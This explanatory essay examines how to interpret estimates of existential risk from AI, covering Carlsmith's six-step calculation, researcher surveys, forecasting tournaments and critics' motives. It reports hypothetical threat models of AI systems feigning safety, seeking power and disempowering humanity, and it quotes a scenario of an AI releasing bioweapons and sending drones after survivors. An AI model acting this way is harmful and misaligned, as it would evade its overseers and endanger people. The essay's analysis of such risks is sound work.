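A gut feeling can be worth having when it comes from practice. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse, and a doctor would be unwise to ignore it, because the nurse has watched hundreds of patients and learned each time whether the feeling was right. Nobody has been able to test their gut feelings about human extinction in this way.

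This is close to Harford's objection. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an outcome precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford says that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI causing disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters. A good record on those would be stronger evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction if large disasters have the same causes as small ones.

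Harford also doubts that an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but never thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company unprepared. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether to spend its money on guarding against engineered viruses or on controlling AI agents.

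Pinker complains that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three without giving dates. He adds that this is higher than Marco Rubio's betting-market odds of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The two numbers differ in kind, because traders in that market will win or lose money when the party chooses its candidate. In his September letter, Pinker wrote that bets should be about "verifiable predictions". Someone who bet on extinction could never collect, and without a date, neither could someone who bet against it, because extinction could still happen later.

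Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces a November podcast episode with Pinker by asking where "those precise-sounding estimates" come from. Some estimates sound less precise: Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, wavered between 5% and 50%, and that Altman has "never known how to put an exact number" on the probability of doom. Wright complains that a percentage still makes a hunch look objective.

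Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just “a report of subjective uncertainty”*, explains how stating a personal credence as a probability misleads people through no fault of their own. Among people who habitually state their credences, "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most other people meet probabilities in rain forecasts, polls and the odds for an operation, so when an expert at an AI company gives them a number, they assume it came from a well-understood procedure and take it more seriously than a guess. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. You would be angry even if the number was the adviser's sincere opinion.

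Valentine suggests four other ways to answer the question, each with a drawback:

- Explain that there are no good models and that researchers disagree, then give the number. People who quote it will usually leave out the explanation.
- Say that there is "a small but serious chance". This loses the estimate.
- Quote the median from a survey of researchers. This is accurate, but it isn't the speaker's own view.
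- Decline to give a number, but call the risk far too high. Valentine thinks this conveys hardly anything.

Gold wants AI companies' employees to explain how things could go wrong without giving percentages. He argues that epidemiologists could give useful figures during the COVID pandemic because they could base them on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. This is a good reason not to present a p(doom) as a finding, but a weaker reason to keep it private, because a listener can't tell from the word "could" alone how worried the speaker is.

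The same objections apply to low numbers. Someone who says the risk is 0.1% hasn't counted any cases or tested any model either. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes a related criticism of a blogger who accepts that the difficulty of predicting AI's future counts against extreme confidence in either direction, but is still more confident of a good outcome than the average expert.

### Carlsmith's calculation

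Most public estimates are given without the reasoning behind them, but Carlsmith's 2021 report explains how he reached his. To estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, he divided the question into six steps and gave a probability for each, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
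| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
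| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which AI seeks power but not all the steps hold. By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he had come to think more likely.

Carlsmith gave reasons for his low figures. For step 3, he thought that a system pretending to be safe was possible but a "fairly specific behavior" that developers would be looking out for, and that ordinary testing would reveal many other problems. For step 5, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina did, which is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone. A reader who disagrees with his estimate can identify which steps they would change. Someone who shares Boudry's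 doubts about bad goals would lower the figure for step 3, while someone who trusts safeguards would lower the figures for steps 4 and 5.

The result is sensitive to small changes. This is what happens to the 5.1% if one credence moves by ten percentage points and the others stay where they are:

| Step changed | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 5.8% |
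| 3 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Each change has a small effect, but together they move the answer by a factor of nearly eight. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Wright's word "vibes" is unfair to the reasoning behind the steps, but it is a reasonable description of how the exact number was chosen.

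AI's progress since 2021 has mostly affected the first two steps. Someone who now regards both as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other four probabilities, gets 9.9%. That is nearly double the original estimate, with no change of mind about whether such systems would be dangerous. But the 40% for step 3 may now be too low. Carlsmith chose it partly because "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling what AI systems aim for, and if the systems arrive in 2027, developers will have had much less time.

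### How multiplying can mislead

People have long argued about whether this method makes the risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls one version of the problem the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses several ways it could affect his own estimate.

Multiplying the separate probabilities of each step can give the wrong answer if the steps are correlated. For example, several safeguards might all fail because companies are racing each other. Suppose a catastrophe happens if three safeguards all fail, and we could be in either of two equally likely situations. In the bad one, AI is hard to align and companies are careless, so each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing. In the good one, each has a 10% chance. If we don't know which situation we are in, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, the average of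 0.9³ and 0.1³. It is higher because if the first safeguard fails, we are probably in the bad situation, which raises the chance of the second failing from 50% to 82%.

Carlsmith's method allows for connections between the steps, because each of his credences assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the credences is then correct, but only if he managed to imagine a world where AI had already done $1 trillion of damage and asked what he would expect next. He warns that this is difficult and that people may treat the steps as less connected than they are.

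Dividing a risk into more steps can also lower the estimate. Many people hesitate to give any claim about the future more than 90%. Someone with this habit who uses ten steps can't reach a total above 35%, and with twenty steps the limit is 12%, even if the risk is much higher. Carlsmith reworked his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This only weakly confirms his estimate, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent. He also points out that using fewer steps can mislead, since one broad step can hide several things that all have to happen.

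The calculation leaves out some routes to disaster. Carlsmith describes his figure as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. He also excludes cases in which people use AI to do harm. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that defining a risk narrowly lowers the estimate and can give readers a false sense of security. The commenter suggested giving a broader estimate alongside it. If other AI-related causes carried a separate 5% risk, for example, the total would be about 10%.

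Pessimists can use the same arithmetic in the opposite direction. Suppose humanity will survive only if researchers find a way to align superintelligence, every leading company adopts it, governments stop everyone else, and the solution keeps working as AI improves. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving, so the risk is 59%. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is doom or safety. The underlying disagreement, which no method of calculation can settle, is over whether disaster needs many things to go wrong or survival needs many things to go right.

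Vivid stories tend to make a risk look too large. Pinker begins his November essay with a passage from AI 2027 in which an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Such details make the ending easier to picture, but each one makes the whole story less likely. If four such details each have a 50% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 6%. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own scenario, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were generally wrong.

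But finding a flaw in a story doesn't show that the risk is low. If the chemical spray wouldn't work, an AI system might use something else. Each story describes only one way a catastrophe could happen, so its probability is lower, perhaps much lower, than the total probability of a catastrophe.

### What to ask about a number

Before comparing two estimates, a reader should check which outcome each one covers. Wright puts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% beside an earlier one of about 80%. The recent figure is for AI killing all humans within ten years. The earlier one was for "existential risk from AI", which is broader, and Wright gives no deadline for it. Hubinger could hold both views at once, so the lower figure need not mean a change of mind.

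A forecast date also needs care, because the most likely year for an event can still be unlikely. As Pinker notes, the year in the title of AI 2027 was its authors' "modal (most likely) year", and their median dates were "somewhat longer". If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is their most likely year, but they still see an 85% chance that the event will happen in another year or never.

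A probability of doom also depends on what is assumed. Carlsmith could truthfully have given three very different figures from the credences in his table. They imply a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The chance rises to 8% assuming that people become able to build the systems in question, and to 38% assuming that power-seeking AI has already done $1 trillion of damage. A headline writer could use any of these figures, but only the 5% is a forecast of what will happen.

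Finally, readers should ask how the person reached the number. If there is a calculation, they can put in their own figures and see whether the answer changes. If there isn't, it can help to ask the same person about other dangers. Some people are more optimistic than others in general, and another point in the comment on Carlsmith's draft was that this affects comparisons between risks less than single estimates. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending civilisation, and nuclear war and pandemics 20% each, may just be pessimistic in general. If they give the other two 1% each, they are worried about AI in particular. Whether anyone else should share that worry depends on the person's reasons and on how good their judgement is on such questions.

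## Which experts and forecasters to believe

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this raised the question of what "expert" even meant. Anyone who relies on an expert to estimate AI risk faces the same question. Hinton and LeCun disagree widely about the danger, yet they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio, who sides with Hinton.

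### Goldman's problem

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). The layperson can't settle the question directly, or they wouldn't need an expert. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they could use instead:

1. The arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other side.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
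3. What people who can judge expertise think of them, as shown by degrees, prizes and posts.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Arguments are more useful for deciding whom to believe about AI risk than in many technical disputes, because most of the debate is in ordinary language. A reader who cannot train an AI system can still notice when one side answers objections and the other ignores them. Goldman thinks this is some evidence about whom to believe, but a ready answer may only show that someone is good at debating.

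Credentials are less helpful for deciding whom to believe. People who build AI systems learn how training works and what the systems can do, but forecasting the effects also takes some knowledge of computer security, war, disease, economics and government. Similarly, an engineer who designs excellent cars isn't necessarily the best person to predict road deaths in 2050. Even if AI researchers were the right people to ask, Hinton and LeCun have both won major prizes, so prizes can't settle their disagreement. Considering who has something to gain doesn't settle it either, since each side accuses the other of self-interest.

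Goldman suggests that track records may be the layperson's best evidence. You don't need to know any astronomy to check whether an eclipse happened on the day an astronomer predicted. But nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so the best substitute is a record of predicting related things, such as the speed of AI progress.

Goldman warns that counting the experts on each side can mislead when their opinions are not independent. Suppose a teacher has a hundred students who believe whatever she believes. Once you know her opinion, you learn nothing new from theirs, because they would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong. A survey of AI researchers is therefore most informative if they reached their views separately, rather than by reading the same few authors.

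### What AI researchers think

The longest-running surveys come from AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Among other things, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

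AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to one of three versions of this question. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%. The third version asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median was higher, at 10%. But loss of control is just one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Since the groups were random, their real opinions were probably similar, and the wording must have produced some of the difference.

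AI Impacts published its 2024 survey only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. One version of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023, and Alexander does not specify which version his figure comes from, so it does not establish that the median doubled in a year. He thinks current numbers would probably be higher, since the researchers answered two years before the incidents of July 2026.

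*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, seems to point the other way. In the summer of 2024, the team invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted the 3,718 written answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. When asked about AI overall, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

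O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a "corrective" to the focus on speculative risks. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, replies "Our survey suggests not", but adds that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. That category had another 4.0%, and "disempowerment" had 1.0%. The three add up to 8.4%, but the combined share may be lower because one answer could count in several categories.

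### Two questions with different answers

The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, think it almost certain that AI will spread misinformation, and name misinformation as the bigger worry. If every researcher in the London survey had ranked extinction second, the survey would have recorded 0% for extinction. A person's greatest worry also depends on how soon they expect something to happen, how easily they can picture it, and whether it affects their own work.

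Both attitudes appeared in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. More than half of respondents thought AI's effect on misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and half of those asked the main question about extinction gave a probability of 5% or more.

The London result is therefore good evidence that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. It is not evidence that they think extinction very unlikely, because nobody asked them how likely they think it is. The AI Impacts result refutes the claim that hardly any AI researchers take the possibility seriously, but it does not show that they worry about it a lot.

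Experts' views on policy don't necessarily show how likely they think extinction is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could want this because of jobs or cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely.

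The highest figures come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not limit the cause to AI.

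| Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 1,580 AI researchers | 2024 | The same | More than half gave at least 10% |
| 4,260 AI researchers | 2024 | The one thing that worries you most about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |

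### Wording and who chooses to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

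Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question about how good or bad such machines would be, but not to the three versions of the extinction question, where respondents who think nobody will ever build such machines can answer 0%. His doubt about careful analysis is more serious. AI Impacts found that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts correctly uses this to show that worried activists did not push the number up. But if people who have hardly considered a question give the same median answer as everyone else, the respondents' expertise may have had little effect on that answer.

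The answer format may matter even more. Ezra Karger and his colleagues gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give the probability of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than in the usual format. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1% in its survey, not 5%. It also points out that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that people who have thought a lot about AI's social effects give slightly higher numbers.

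Survey results also depend on who answers. About 15% of those invited took part in the AI Impacts survey, and about 4% in the London survey (its published rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started). AI Impacts described its topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply and tended to give higher risks, so their lower response rate would have pushed the survey's risk estimate down.

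These precautions make a large bias unlikely, but even a moderate one could change the median. Suppose half of the 15% who answered gave at least 5%, but only 40% of the others would have. Then 41.5% of everyone invited would give at least 5%, and the true median would be below 5%. Even so, a large minority of AI researchers would give at least 5%, so that is the safer conclusion.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, raised two further problems. The six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics, and people with fewer emails to answer, who tend to be more junior, may be more likely to reply. She ignored her own invitation because she does not usually do extra work for strangers.

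Self-selection can have a much greater effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Even before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Some of the difference probably comes from changes to the question and from the two years in between, but people who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. The same is true of the safety leaders, since somebody who thought the risk was negligible would have had little reason to build a career on reducing it. An outsider can learn from their 25% what the field believes, but not whether the field is right.

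### The persuasion tournament

Tetlock dealt with disagreement among credentialed experts by scoring their forecasts. The people who did best in his tournaments became known as superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar describes its four-stage process, which ran from June to October. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

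Karger, the institute's research director, gives the main results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The gap was proportionally wider for AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

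Karger suggests why each side might be wrong. Superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, and experts may be biased towards thinking the risks are high. The tournament couldn't show which explanation was better, and months of discussion brought the groups little closer together. The quality of the discussion varied, and one participant later complained that only about a third of their group had joined in. In a later project, sceptical and worried forecasters studied each other's arguments at length, but this also produced very little agreement.

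The tournament also included questions with early deadlines, so that the institute could start to build the track record that Goldman's layperson needs. In 2025 it scored the forecasts that had come due. Across all subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

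Superforecasters have continued to underestimate how fast AI progresses. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

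### More recent forecasts

The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey from May and June 2026, just before that summer's incidents. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. So superforecasters think AI is likely to cause serious harm, but they doubt that the harm will escalate to global catastrophe.

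The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

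A reader who accepts these figures still has to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who gives each a 50% chance should put the risk by 2100 at about 6%. The events of 2026 make the slow scenario harder to believe, so quoting 2% as the experts' view without mentioning that it assumes this scenario probably understates the risk they would now expect.

Forecasts can also depend on how the question divides up the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, the 272 participants considered 24 AI risks. They thought that if nothing changed, 18 of those risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one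 disaster would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they were all descriptions of the same disaster, it would be 10%. Experts who consider risks one at a time may not notice how high a total risk their answers imply.

### Asking the machines

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the AI forecasting project that Tetlock is part of. Every week a group of leading AI models searches the web and estimates the chance of various disasters. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announced the project, argues that these forecasts could be an important input because the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

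*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts extinction question. The typical answer was about 10%. That question has no deadline and counts permanent disempowerment, while AIRO's has a date and counts deaths, so a model could give both answers without contradicting itself. The AIRO models also do research before they answer.

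Neither result is independent of human opinion. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes p(doom) estimates and reports of the AI Impacts surveys. When 241 models give roughly the same answer as the surveyed researchers, they may be like Goldman's hundred students. AIRO's models can also find human forecasts on the web, so their agreement with a human panel is weaker evidence than agreement between two panels that hadn't seen each other's forecasts.

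AIRO is, however, accurate on ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Alexander thinks the next task is to learn how quickly their accuracy declines on less ordinary questions, such as conditional questions about how one event would change the chance of another. AIRO uses conditional questions when it varies the speed of AI progress.

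### What short-range accuracy shows

A good record on short-range forecasts shows that a forecaster can weigh evidence, avoid wishful thinking and use numbers consistently, which should help with any question. A record on AI progress also tests part of the argument about AI risk, because the danger depends partly on how capable AI becomes and how soon.

The Olympiad result shows roughly how much this should count. The experts had thought it 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had (8.6 ÷ 2.3), so by the likelihood test it favours the experts' picture of AI progress by 3.7 to 1. The results of several other AI forecasts also favoured the experts, but they should not all count in full, because one mistake about the general speed of progress could explain them all. A superforecaster whose low estimate of the risk rested on expecting slow progress should now raise that estimate.

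None of this tests a forecaster's views about safeguards or AI systems' goals. In its 2025 review, the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their worry about extinction, so picking the best short-range forecasters would not have favored either the more worried or the less worried side.

Small probabilities are also hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 0.38% chance, but the true chance is 3%. There is a 54% chance that none of the events will happen, and the forecaster will look perfectly accurate. If the true chance is 0.38%, the probability of seeing none is 93%. Twenty such forecasts are therefore hardly enough to distinguish 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction, from 3%, the median AI expert's. A hundred forecasts would be a much better test, since the probabilities of seeing none would be 5% and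 68%, but few people have made that many forecasts of such unlikely events and waited to see what happened.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more basic objection that forecasters have no useful reference class for extinction from AI. A reference class is a set of similar past events, which forecasters usually start from and then adjust. Tetlock has argued that this works even for surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, since other empires and governments have fallen. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but the essay finds none of these close enough. If that is right, superforecasters lose their main advantage on this question, but experts do not gain one, because they have no better set of past cases.

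### Deferring in practice

Deference means adopting a view because someone better placed to judge holds it. Most people rightly defer to their dentist. On AI risk, they first have to decide whom to defer to, and then how to turn a range of answers into one.

Even taking an average involves a choice. The 2023 AI Impacts question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A small group of very worried respondents can raise the mean a great deal but has little effect on the median.

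Another method is to weight each group's estimate by the chance that the group is right. Suppose one group puts a risk at 25%, another puts the same risk at 0.4%, and you are 90% confident in the second group. Your own estimate should be about 2.9% (0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 0.4%), roughly seven times the second group's. To get down to 1%, you would need to be nearly 98% confident in that group. This is a good reason not to ignore a worried minority, even if you think it is probably mistaken. But the method also gives extreme claims a lot of influence. If you give a 2% weight to everyone who is certain of doom, a few such people will determine your answer, so you need a reason to give a group weight beyond the size of its estimate.

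Some people instead discount the experts' estimate. They hear "10%", reason that people who study a danger tend to have feared it already, and settle on 1%. This reasoning has some merit, as the Harvard audience shows, but discounting in this way has several faults.

The size of the discount is usually a guess. Todd compared company leaders' predictions of AI progress with what happened, and suggests that if they expect something in six months, we should assume it will take between six and 18. Nobody can make that comparison for predictions of extinction, so there is no evidence for dividing the predicted probability by ten rather than by two or by fifty. Where forecasts of the speed of AI progress could be checked, most experts had expected too little, so their forecasts needed to be raised rather than discounted.

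Lowering experts' risk estimates to account for self-selection makes sense only where there was self-selection. This adjustment suits the 59 safety leaders much better than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, whose median was still 5% among those who had barely thought about the subject. Experts may also have already adjusted their estimates for disagreement. If a researcher privately leans towards 20% but says 10% because respected colleagues disagree, a listener who halves the number again for the same reason counts the disagreement twice.

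Dividing the odds is also a better way to discount expert forecasts than dividing the probability. Someone who always divides the probability by ten can never go above 10%, even if every expert becomes certain of disaster. Dividing the odds still reflects doubt about the experts, but it lets a strong enough consensus outweigh that doubt. If the experts say 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and a tenfold discount makes them 1 to 190, or about 0.5%. If the experts say 50%, the discounted figure is about 9%, and if they say 99%, it is about 91%.

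Finally, somebody who discounts the experts' estimate by a factor of a thousand because the idea sounds absurd is relying on their own opinion, not deferring to experts. They may have good reasons for that opinion, but they should defend it as their own.

A layperson often does better to defer to experts on parts of the question than on the final number. AI researchers know more than outsiders about what current systems can do, and security specialists know which attacks ordinary precautions would have stopped. Epidemiologists can judge whether a proposed pathogen could spread as a scenario requires. A layperson can put these answers into a calculation like Carlsmith's and see what they imply. Some steps will have no specialist with a proven record, especially whether training will produce systems with lasting goals of their own. A layperson can compare the arguments on those steps, but no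 one's word should settle them yet.

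## Do the motives of those who warn or dismiss matter?

In the debate about AI risk, each side tries to discredit the other by asking who gains. Critics of the warnings make three claims, often in the same article:

1. The warnings are marketing.
2. The warnings distract people from the harm AI already does.
3. Belief in the danger spreads for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is true.

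Warnings about a real danger can also make money for some people, draw attention away from other problems, and spread because they are frightening. Houses do burn down, even though companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, news about fires takes up space that could have gone to burglaries, and people repeat stories about fires because flames are frightening.

### When a motive weakens testimony

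A motive makes people's claims weaker evidence if it leads them to say the same thing whether or not it is true. Suppose one roofer recommends a new roof to 95% of the customers who need one and 90% of those who don't. By the likelihood test, the recommendation is almost no evidence of a bad roof, because it is only about 1.06 times as likely when the customer needs a new roof as when they don't. Another roofer makes the same profit on each job, and so has the same reason to lie, but recommends a new roof to 95% of those who need one and 10% of those who don't. That recommendation is 9.5 times as likely when the customer needs a new roof, so the motive has made only the first roofer's advice unreliable.

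Even the first roofer's word isn't evidence that your roof is sound, because it leaves you knowing as little as before. If the roofer takes you up a ladder and points at a hole, the motive hardly matters, because you can see the hole yourself. Motives therefore matter more for a figure like Hubinger's 10%, which listeners have to take on trust, than for an argument whose premises they can examine.

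In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) treats attacks on the character and motives of people who warn of a danger as noise, which good procedures filter out "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its rocket seals warned that it was too cold to launch safely. A NASA official said he was "appalled", the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price adds that people with something to lose from a warning have a reason to disrespect whoever gives it.

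### Are the warnings marketing?

The claim that warnings about AI are marketing starts from a plausible premise. In a June 2026 declaration, mathematicians said that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Saying that a product could end civilisation is one way to make it sound powerful.

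But two of the critics who wrote during the September alarm did not accuse the speakers of lying. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thinks that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith. He argues that alarm can work as salesmanship whatever the speaker intends, and that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond everyone else, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves.

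Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also sets sincerity aside, arguing that talk of extinction is convenient for AI companies whatever their leaders believe. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. A simpler explanation is that the executives spoke within days of Coxon's resignation, which had already put extinction in the news.

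Alexander answers the cruder claim that the companies invented the danger. He describes three versions of it. In one, the companies are advertising how powerful AI is. In another, they want to distract people from its present harms. In the most popular, they want rules that only a few large companies could meet. He gives three replies:

- Experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried.
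- Company leaders said the same before they had companies.
- As corporate plots, these would be "incredibly dumb".

His best example of the second is Amodei, who took part in a long debate on AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety.

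This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the fear to sell a product, but it doesn't show that he is right or that Anthropic gains nothing from the fear now. It also means the fear came before the company. If worried people founded Anthropic and hired others who shared their worry, the number of worried employees there is weak evidence of danger, for the same reason as the 25% figure from AI safety leaders.

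Alexander's claim about unaffiliated experts goes a little further than his evidence. The AI Impacts survey shows that many academics are worried, but to show that they are *just as* worried as company employees, he would need to compare the two groups. He also lists Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Testimony from people who left is still useful, because some of them gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

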